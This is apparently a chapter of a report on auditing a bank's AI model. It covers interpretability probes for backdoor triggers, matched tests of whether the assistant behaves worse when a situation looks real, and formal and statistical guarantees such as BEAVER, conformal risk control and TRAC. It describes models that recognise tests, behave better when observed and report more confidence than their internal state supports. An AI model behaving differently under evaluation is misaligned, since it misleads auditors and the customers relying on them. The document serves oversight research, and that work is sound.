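White-box access gives an auditor evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. Srivastava considers a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags inputs that activate the dangerous behaviour. Let γ be the share of triggers the probe recognizes minus the share of other inputs it wrongly flags. To estimate the violation rate in use to within e, with a chance of failure of at most η, it is enough to examine

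m = 18 / (γ² · e²) · log(12 / η)

inputs. If the probe recognizes 95% of triggers and wrongly flags 5% of other inputs, γ is 0.9. An estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence then takes about 49,000 inputs, and one within a single point takes about 1.2 million. The trigger's rarity in testing no longer appears in the formula, but the inputs have to come from real use. Someone also has to build the probe, which is difficult if nobody knows what the trigger is.

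Work on real models has produced less certain evidence. In the Mythos 5 package incident, Anthropic had complete access to its own model, but its analyses of internal activity only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state. The strongest findings came from replays and from reading the model's reasoning. That reasoning is an imperfect source because models don't always write down what influences them, and it may become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

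An auditor with the weights could also try to measure the effect that cheema wants reported. The auditor could run the same audit again while adding a vector to the model's internal activity, as Angell and colleagues did to weaken refusals. This could suppress the signs of test recognition. If violations became more common, that would suggest that test recognition had been reducing them. But changing a model's internal activity can make it behave worse in other ways, so the auditor would also need a control run with a random vector of the same size. Only the provider could do this for the bank's assistant.

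### Varying the apparent stakes

Without access to the model's internals, the bank can run a matched comparison that varies only how real the situation appears. Suppose the auditor takes 2,000 requests that come close to breaking the identity norm and runs each in two versions. One uses ordinary-looking account data, and the other adds a line to the system prompt saying that this is a practice environment with the usual rules. In 24 pairs the assistant breaks the norm only in the ordinary version, and in 8 pairs it does so only in the practice version. The violation rate is therefore 0.8 percentage points higher when the situation looks real, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.4 points and a p-value of about 0.007 from McNemar's test.

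The phrase "with the usual rules" is necessary because without it the assistant could reasonably treat details of an invented account as harmless, and the auditor would be measuring a disagreement about the norm. The bank should also vary whether the customer has permission, because hints about authorization changed Opus 4.7's behaviour when it had already identified its target as real. Based on the OpenAI study, the bank could vary a third feature, the apparent purpose of the test, for example by putting the same request among questions about fraud in one version and among questions about customer service in another.

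The bank can't simply tell the model that the conversation is real, because real conversations seldom include such a statement and it may itself look like part of a test. Differences between the versions are also hard to interpret if the model recognizes both as tests, because the experiment then compares stronger and weaker suspicion. Before relying on the result, the auditor can mix both versions with real conversations and ask separate copies of the model to label each conversation as a test or real use. If the copies label nearly all the ordinary-looking versions as tests, finding no difference between the two versions is very weak evidence about how the assistant treats real customers.

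## What formal methods can prove about a language model

A formal proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test, whereas an auditor who judges a system by its outputs can miss behaviour that the tests did not trigger.

A formal guarantee has three parts. The first is a *formal specification*, which is a norm written in a language with exact meaning so that a program can check it. The second is a description of everything the system can do. The third is a proof that every behaviour the description allows meets the specification.

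For the tool that looks up accounts for the bank's assistant, the specification could be that the tool returns data on an account only if the customer in the current session has passed the identity check for that account. The description is the tool's source code, plus assumptions about the programs it relies on, such as the one that records identity checks. If the code tests that record on every path before returning data, the specification holds for any customer, in any language, whatever request the language model sends. But the proof relies on the record and doesn't show that the person who passed the check is the account holder. A fraudster who had stolen a customer's card and phone and knew her address could pass the check, and the tool would then return her balance without violating the specification.

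This proof needs no understanding of the language model. Proving something about the model itself is much harder.

### Verifying a neural network

Older verifiers try to prove that a neural network's output stays within limits for every input in a given range. A typical range is one image plus every version of it in which each pixel changes at most slightly.

Suppose one unit of a network computes y = 2a − b, where a can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and b anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Then y lies between 1.2 and 1.8 for all of the infinitely many inputs. Suppose the next unit computes z = y − a. A verifier that tracks only the ranges of y and a puts z between 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1 and 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. But z equals a − b, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the specification requires z to stay above 0.2, the network meets the specification, but this verifier can't prove that it does. The verifier is *sound*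 because it never approves a network that breaks the specification, but *incomplete* because it sometimes fails to approve one that meets it. Complete verifiers avoid such failures, usually by splitting the problem into smaller cases, which takes far more computation.

These methods don't transfer easily to the bank's assistant, because rephrasing a question or switching to Spanish is not a small numerical change to an input. The assistant's answers are also partly random, so the specification has to concern the probability of a violation.

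### Bounding the risk for one prompt

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) computes a *sound bound* on such a probability for one prompt. A sound bound is a limit that is proved to hold, so it doesn't depend on sampling luck.

BEAVER works for norms that, once broken, stay broken however the answer continues. If the assistant begins with "Yes" when an unverified customer asks whether her balance is above £400, nothing it adds will undo the leak. BEAVER can therefore drop every answer that begins this way without generating the rest.

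The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.2, or "Yes" with probability 0.1. BEAVER repeats three steps:

1. Choose the unfinished opening with the highest probability.
2. Run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and discard the continuations that break the norm.
3. Update the two limits on P, the chance that the whole answer complies.

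The lower limit on P is the total probability of the finished answers that comply. The upper limit adds the probability of every unfinished answer that has not yet broken the norm, on the assumption that they will all comply.

In the example, BEAVER next expands A. After A, the answer ends with probability 0.5, continues with C with probability 0.4, and breaks the norm with probability 0.1. The finished answer "A" has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the opening "A C" has probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The last row of the table assumes that after "A C" the answer ends with probability 0.8, continues with probability 0.1, and breaks the norm with probability 0.1.

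| After expanding | Finished and compliant | Unfinished and compliant so far | Limits on P | Proved risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | at least 0% |
| The empty answer | 0 | 0.7 + 0.2 | 0 to 0.90 | at least 10% |
| A | 0.35 | 0.28 + 0.2 | 0.35 to 0.83 | at least 17% |
| A C | 0.574 | 0.028 + 0.2 | 0.574 to 0.802 | at least 19.8% |

The limits are valid at every step, so the auditor can stop once the range is narrow enough. They are valid because every compliant answer either is already among the finished answers or begins with one of the unfinished openings, and the answers that share an opening can't together be more probable than the opening itself.

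A modern model has about 150,000 possible tokens, so BEAVER also prunes the least likely branches. It adds their probability to the upper limit, which keeps both limits valid but leaves a wider gap between them.

### What BEAVER found

Suresh and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters for four kinds of violation: revealing real email addresses from the Enron corpus (a public collection of a bankrupt company's emails), writing insecure code, agreeing with stereotypes and producing toxic language. BEAVER could run the model up to 100 times per prompt. A prompt counted as risky if BEAVER proved that the chance of a violation was at least 10%.

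Each model's risk varied widely by property. Qwen3-4B was risky on 63% of the email prompts and 44% of the code prompts, but on none of the stereotype or toxicity prompts. Mistral-Nemo was risky on 82% of the stereotype prompts and 2% of the toxicity prompts. A low figure may mean only that the limits were too loose to prove the risk. Suresh and colleagues suspect this of Llama-3.2-3B, which looked safest overall but nearly always used up its budget.

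A sampling method with ten times the budget was also run on six of the models. It draws complete answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, so its limits are sound too. The table shows the average share of prompts that each method proved risky.

| Property | Prompts | Longest answer, in tokens | BEAVER | Sampling, ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked email address | 100 | 16 | 54.5% | 54.7% |
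| Insecure code | 204 | 32 | 25.0% | 8.8% |
| Agreement with a stereotype | 320 | 48 | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Toxic language | 318 | 32 | 10.3% | 4.0% |

BEAVER proved 2.5 to 3.3 times as many prompts risky as sampling did on three properties. It had no advantage on email addresses, where answers are so short that sampling covers most of the possible ones. The comparison doesn't show that ordinary testing would miss these risks. The sampling budget allows about 31 answers of 32 tokens, and if each had a 10% chance of a violation, an auditor would see at least one 96% of the time. At this level of risk, BEAVER's main benefit is a proof instead of a statistical confidence level.

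The same approach can measure correctness. On school mathematics problems, BEAVER put Qwen3-4B's average chance of a correct answer between 34.3% and 35.6%, a range about a seventh as wide as the one from sampling. Among three larger models, only one ranking is provable: Llama-3.3-70B (43.5% to 45.4%) is ahead of Qwen3-30B (40.4% to 42.6%). Qwen2.5-14B's range (39.5% to 43.9%) overlaps both, although Suresh and colleagues say that the ranges clearly rank all three.

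### Why the bank can't yet use it

Answers in these tests had at most 48 tokens, but the bank's assistant often writes longer ones. If each token of a typical answer has a probability of 90%, a 16-token answer has a probability of about 19%, and a 100-token answer about 1 in 38,000. With 100 runs of the model, BEAVER would finish hardly any long answers, so its lower bound on compliance would stay near zero.

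BEAVER is also better at proving that a prompt is risky than that it is safe. The pruned branches held 2% to 8% of the probability on average, depending on the property, and all of them could end in violations. With these settings, BEAVER typically couldn't prove that the risk was below a few percent, but the bank wants to know whether it is below 0.1%. Pruning less and using more compute would help, but nobody has shown that this would be enough.

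The prompts were also mostly adversarial. One told the model to ignore secure coding practices because nobody cares about security. The results therefore don't estimate how often ordinary users would run into a violation.

Finally, the proof covers only the property that the checker tests. For toxicity, the property was that a classifier called Detoxify gives the text a score of at most 0.5. BEAVER proves how often the score would exceed 0.5, so an insult that Detoxify misses doesn't count as a violation. The bank's auditor would need a program that recognizes every indirect way of confirming a balance, and would still face the judge's errors described earlier.

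Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree for rare violations. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless answers to derive a direction that makes harm more likely, then use it to steer the search instead of following the most likely branches. They add up the original model's probabilities for the harmful answers they find. This total can't exceed the true risk, which is the probability of all harmful answers combined, so a poor direction makes the lower bound weaker but not invalid.

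In one example, Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to a single prompt with the model's randomness set fairly low. They saw no harmful answer, and the ordinary confidence interval for the risk started at zero. Finding even one harmful branch would have proved that the risk is above zero. But their method proves only a lower limit on the risk, so they still use the sampling interval for the upper limit.

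### From one prompt to many

In the formula for the violation rate, BEAVER bounds v(c), the chance of a violation in one context, but not P(c), the share of conversations in that context. An auditor who wants an overall rate still has to sample contexts.

Suresh and colleagues combine proof with sampling. They took one email prompt, drew 50 adversarial introductions at random from a stated distribution, and ran BEAVER on the prompt with each one. BEAVER proved Llama-3.2-3B risky in 29 cases, which gives a 95% interval of 43% to 72% for the share of all such introductions that BEAVER would prove risky. BEAVER's result for each prompt is a proof, but the interval depends on the sample.

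The bank could do the same with 3,000 conversation openings from its logs. If its share of Spanish speakers then grew, the proved limits for each opening would remain valid and the auditor would only have to reweight them. New kinds of conversation would need new proofs. Every existing proof would also have to be redone if an engineer changed a line of the system prompt or the provider updated the weights, because the calculation depends on the exact prompt and weights. The proofs also don't cover triggers that are missing from the sampled prompts.

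BEAVER needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The bank's provider could run it, but an outside auditor would struggle to, because most services return only a few of these probabilities or none.

### Guarantees from calibration data

Another family of methods treats the model as a black box and controls when it may answer. *Conformal risk control* sets this rule using labelled examples, called calibration data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studies the method for tasks such as extracting names from text. Each answer gets a reliability score, for example how often the model repeats it when asked again. The system gives answers that score at or above a threshold and withholds the rest.

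To set the threshold, the auditor starts with the strictest and computes an upper limit on the error rate among the answers that pass:

limit = observed error rate + √(log(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of labelled answers that pass and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. If the limit is within the target, the auditor tries a looser threshold, and stops at the first failure. Suppose the target is 10% and δ is also 10%. If 306 labelled answers pass and 3% of them are wrong, the limit is 3% + 7% = 10%, which is just good enough.

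The choice of formula matters a great deal for the bank's much lower limits. To certify a violation rate of at most 0.1% with the same δ, the formula above needs about 1.5 million answers with no violations. A formula that accounts for how little the results vary needs about 7,000. A third method, which multiplies evidence together as the sequential tests described earlier do, needs at least about 4,600.

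Sometimes no formula can help. Let μ be the error rate if the system answers everything and α the target. If the system answers a share p of requests at the target error rate and every withheld answer would have been wrong, the overall error rate is αp + (1 − p). This is the most it can be, so μ can't exceed it. The system must therefore withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers. One of Kotte's models made errors on 24% of a set of news texts. To bring that down to 10%, it would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, even with a perfect score for telling good answers from bad. If the bank's assistant gave improper advice in 2% of its answers about investing and the limit was 0.5%, the minimum would be only 1.5%. The real figure depends on how well the score picks out improper advice, and with a useless score the assistant would have to withhold everything.

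### What a shift does to calibration

Kotte certified between 51 and 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, depending on the formula. In the main run, none of the certified combinations exceeded its target on test data from the same source as the calibration data.

The guarantee failed when the data source changed. Kotte calibrated the system on one dataset and used it on another, for example on news articles and then on social media posts. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that keeps adjusting the threshold as results come in failed just as often at all seven settings tried. When the change was gradual, that method cut failures from 15 of 25 cases to one.

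A stricter monitor met the target in all 16 transfers. It releases answers only while the accumulated evidence indicates that the target is being met. The error rate was at least 40% on every new dataset, so by the minimum above, any method that meets the target must withhold at least a third of its answers.

This monitor needs feedback on whether each withheld answer would have been right. Kotte proves that without this feedback, no method that ever answers can guarantee the target under every possible shift. The bank could provide it by passing withheld questions to its staff and having them grade the answers the assistant would have given. This is expensive, but the bank needs people to handle those customers anyway.

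### Certificates for whole conversations

C3LLM, described in the section on estimating rates, samples conversations from a stated distribution. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) instead seeks a guarantee against the worst-case user, who sees each answer before choosing the next message but may change only a few characters of a reference message.

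If the assistant has at least a 95% chance of staying safe on every turn, whatever the user does, its chance of staying safe for ten turns is at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and for twenty turns at least 36%. To get a higher lower bound, Liu and colleagues group conversations into a few clusters and measure safety separately for turns within a cluster and turns that move between clusters. In their twenty-turn example, multiplying a 90% chance per turn gives a lower bound of 12%. If 17 turns stay within a cluster at 98% each and three move between clusters at 70% each, the bound rises to 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 24%.

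Even the improved lower limits on the probability that a model stays safe fall quickly as the conversation gets longer. The limit for GPT-4o was 55% over five turns and 32% over ten, and the limit for the much older LLaMA-2-7B was 2% over twenty. Under an attack that escalates gradually, GPT-4o stayed safe for five turns in 78% of 100 trials and for ten turns in 62%. These rates are consistent with the limits, but the limits are far too low to reassure a bank.

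The word "certified" also needs care, because the theorem is exact but its inputs are estimates from 100 samples per cluster. The clusters come from 500 ordinary conversations that may not resemble an attack. The formal guarantee covers changes of up to five characters per message, so nearly every context shift in this audit falls outside it. It would cover a customer who types "balnace", but not one who translates the question, invents an emergency or asks about bonds before asking which fund to buy.

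### Checking the order of events

For norms about the order of events, an auditor can check the language model's record exactly without analyzing the model itself. In TRAC, a method by Alamdari and colleagues, a model labels events and a program checks their order. Each norm is a formula in *linear temporal logic*, a language for statements about sequences, with operators such as "not" (¬), "or" (∨), "always" (□) and "until" (U).

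Let d mean that the assistant reveals an account detail and v that the customer has passed the identity check. The bank's norm is then

□¬d ∨ (¬d U v).

Either the assistant never reveals a detail, or it reveals none until the customer passes the check. The first case is necessary because the "until" operator requires the customer to pass the check eventually, and a customer who only asks about opening hours may never take it.

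After every turn, TRAC rewrites the formula into a condition on the rest of the conversation. If the customer asks about opening hours, neither d nor v is true and the formula stays the same. If the assistant then tells her she has enough for a transfer, d is true but v is not, so the formula becomes false and TRAC reports a violation and the turn that caused it. If she passes the check instead, the formula becomes true and TRAC reports that the norm is permanently satisfied.

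That last verdict shows a gap in the formula. If the session expires and someone else picks up the phone, the assistant should ask again, but the formula no longer requires anything. The bank would have to add a rule that whenever a session expires, the assistant reveals no details until a new check. The program would not have found this omission, because it applied the formula correctly.

### TRAC compared with model judges

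Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on records of language-model agents in three simulated settings: planning deliveries by truck, cooking in a text game, and running science experiments. The agents had to follow rules such as delivering one package before another. With a small model as the labeller, TRAC found violations more accurately than the largest models did when judging the records by themselves. Giving these larger models a correct list of the events at each step didn't reliably help, which suggests that their main difficulty was reasoning about order.

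The correct answers in this test came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels. This approach is reasonable for rules with an exact meaning, but it can't show whether a formula captures what the rule's author intended. The researchers translated the rules into logic by hand in two of the three settings.

A second experiment used artificial records of obvious events, such as a red oval appearing beside a deer, so that only their order mattered. Smaller models had to judge whether one event eventually followed another. Their accuracy began to fall when the events were about ten steps apart and eventually fell to near chance. Frontier models handled this simple rule well but lost accuracy on a more complex one. The bank's identity norm is simple and the bank's conversations are short, so a strong judge might do nearly as well as TRAC. The judges in these experiments had no tools, and a judge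 that could write and run a short program would be doing much the same thing as TRAC.

TRAC's guarantee holds only if the labels are perfect, because one wrong label can change the verdict. The bank's log can supply v exactly, but a model has to recognize d. If the model wrongly reports an account detail in 0.5% of turns, TRAC would raise a false alarm in about 5% of ten-turn conversations in which the customer never takes the check.

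An extended version of TRAC samples possible next steps, estimates the chance of a violation within three steps, and intervenes to prevent one if the chance is too high. It can choose the best of five alternative outputs, remind the model of the part of the rule it hasn't yet met, or switch to a copy of the model whose only instructions are to obey the rules. Each combination of agent and setting had fewer violations with at least one of these interventions, with no significant loss in task performance. The best intervention varied, so the bank would have to test all three on its own assistant.

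### Verifying the software around the model

The account tool from the start of this section gives a stronger guarantee than any of these, because a model can't reveal a balance it has never received. Proofs about ordinary software used to be too expensive for most companies. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Language models are making such proofs much easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits these models because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced a large project of this kind. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing tests for 123 open-source libraries into specifications and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions, and a separate program, Rocq, checked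 the proofs. The work exposed bugs that years of testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory.

Writing the right specification remains difficult. For *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications and proofs for 500 real problems in open-source software and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them. The model's fixes passed all the hidden tests for 85.0% of the problems. That share fell to 58.2% after other models searched for inputs on which each fix behaved differently from the known correct one, so nearly a third of the fixes that passed the tests were flawed.

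When the model received a correct formal specification, its success rate on the hidden tests rose to about 95%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other models. The faulty ones usually described some of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest. In one example, the edges of a chart cut off part of the data. The correct specification requires that every point lie inside the frame and that each side of the frame touch a point. With only the first requirement, a frame a thousand times too large would also have passed the proof.

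At the bank, someone could prove that the balance tool never returns data before the identity check but overlook the tool that lists recent payments. The proof would be valid, but the assistant could still reveal a customer's recent payments before checking the user's identity.

### The case for guaranteed-safe AI, and the objections

Some researchers want to extend such methods so that developers can prove that powerful AI systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that world model.

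The argument for formal methods is strongest for failures that testing can't rule out. No practical sample can show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion uses, and a model that detects tests can pass them all. A proof about every possible behaviour doesn't depend on what the model does during the audit. The effort needed to write proofs was once the main practical objection, but it is falling fast.

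The remaining objections concern the property being proved. Many norms are hard to state exactly, including the line between a general remark about bonds and personal advice. Alamdari and colleagues warn that a formula can miss much of a rule's social meaning, and that choosing what to formalize also means choosing whose interests count. An auditor could define improper advice as whatever a classifier flags, as Suresh and colleagues did with toxicity, but then every mistake the classifier makes would carry over into the proof.

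An exact statement of a norm can still be wrong. Ma and colleagues accept that no formal guarantee can show that a specification matches what people meant in ordinary language. Instead, they test each specification by looking for correct programs that it rejects and faulty ones that it accepts. The bank could similarly check whether the formula classifies past conversations the same way its lawyers did.

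The environment is hard to model even for ordinary programs. Anthropic's proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simplified version of the Linux operating system, as РБК-Украина reports, and the company stresses that the verified software may still contain other errors. A world model that includes people would have to describe far more, such as how a thief might trick a customer into passing the identity check for them. Nobody has a description of human behaviour accurate enough for a proof that relies on it to mean much.

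These objections are persuasive against a promise to prove a whole assistant safe, but much weaker against proofs about a narrow part of it. The bank can state exactly when its account tool may return data, and the recent progress has probably made it practical to prove that the tool obeys. The bank has no specification worth proving for the advice norm, so it has to rely on sampling, red-teaming and human judgement there. Alamdari and colleagues also warn that monitoring technology can make companies overconfident. The bank should therefore publish the exact specification and assumptions beside any claim that its assistant is "verified".

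The table compares the methods. It separates proofs about the model from proofs about the surrounding code because they require different access and a context shift affects them differently.

| Method | What it can establish | Scope | Access needed | What survives a context shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The violation rate is below a limit, at a stated confidence | The population sampled, as the judge graded it | Recent conversations and the deployed system | Results for each group, after reweighting, if the system is unchanged and the sample included the group |
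| Red-teaming | The system can break the norm | The failures found | The deployed system; weights allow stronger attacks | Known failures, as cases to test again; a clean search says little about new contexts |
| Statistical certification | The risk stays within a target, at a stated confidence | Data like the calibration data, or the stated kinds of conversation | Outputs and labelled examples; some scores need token probabilities | Usually nothing, without new labelled data or feedback on every answer |
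| Proof about the model | The chance of a violation lies between two limits | One prompt, with fixed weights and settings | The probabilities of all possible next tokens | The limits for each prompt already checked, until the weights, settings or instructions change |
| Proof about the surrounding code | A specified action cannot happen | Every input, under the stated assumptions | The code and a list of what it relies on | The whole guarantee for new users, languages and models, until the code, the tools or the assumptions change |
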